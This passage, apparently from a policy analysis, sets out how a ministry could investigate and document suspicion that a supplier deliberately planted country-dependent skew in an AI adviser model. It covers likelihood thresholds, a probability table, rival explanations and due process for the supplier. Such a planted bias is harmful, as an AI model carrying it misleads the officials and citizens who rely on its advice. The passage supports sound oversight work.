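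There is no generally accepted answer, but most proposed answers support treating protection and blame differently. Kaplow argues that decisions about future conduct should use base rates, just as a doctor uses the frequency of a disease to interpret a test. If the ministry has good evidence that a supplier's country matters, it can therefore consider the country when deciding how closely to check a model or whether to suspend it. Ross notes that relying on demographic statistics such as race or sex raises moral concerns of its own, and nationality raises similar ones.

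An accusation should also rest on evidence about what this supplier did. One way to ensure this is to require that evidence to have a combined likelihood ratio of at least 19, which would raise the probability of guilt from 50% to at least 95% without relying on the base rate. In the invented case, the deleted log has a ratio of 10, so it would not be enough by itself. A second independent finding with a ratio of 2 would bring the combined ratio to 20 and meet the requirement, though the overall probability would still have to reach 95%.

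### What a written finding should contain

The ministry should record its decision in a document that someone outside the investigation could check. The document should begin with the thresholds, the costs used to set them and the date the ministry fixed them. It should then state how probable each claim is and how confident the investigators are in that probability. Jellema discusses proposals to set a separate standard for confidence, which some legal systems have adopted. US intelligence rules also treat probability and confidence separately.

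For the invented case, the central part of the finding might look like this. The first three probabilities assume that repeated replays had confirmed the skew and traced it to the model.

| Claim | Probability that it and all earlier claims are true | Confidence | Main rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The advice is skewed | 99% | High | Chance |
| The skew depends on the country's name | 95% | High | Other differences between the crisis questions and the comparison questions |
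| It comes from the model | 90% | Moderate | Slanted documents that the system retrieved |
| Someone put it there on purpose | 47% | Low, because the base rate is assumed | Ordinary bias |
| The supplier did it | 24% | Low, because its share of the blame is assumed | An intruder or a data seller |

Investigators should say how they tested each rival explanation and what result they would have expected if it were true. They should also list any evidence they asked for but did not get, and why. A missing access log means something different if the supplier refused to provide it than if nobody requested it.

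The ministry should show the supplier the unclassified evidence and let it reply before taking any step that would damage the supplier's reputation, as the court in *Hesai* required for a public listing. The finding should include the reply and a note of whether it changed any of the probabilities. An innocent supplier may be able to clear up a misunderstanding in a day, for instance by showing that the unauthorised change was a repair that someone forgot to record. If the ministry has to suspend the adviser before it can hear from the supplier, it should ask for the reply immediately afterwards.

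Finally, the document should state which responses passed their thresholds, who approved them and when the ministry will review them. Jellema notes that regular review makes a mistaken detention less harmful because the authorities can correct it, and the same is true of mistakenly suspending a model. In the invented case, the ministry could review the suspension after 30 days, or earlier if the supplier hands over its logs. If nobody has found further evidence by then, the ministry should reconsider the suspension based on the likely harms at that time, which may have fallen if the crisis is over.
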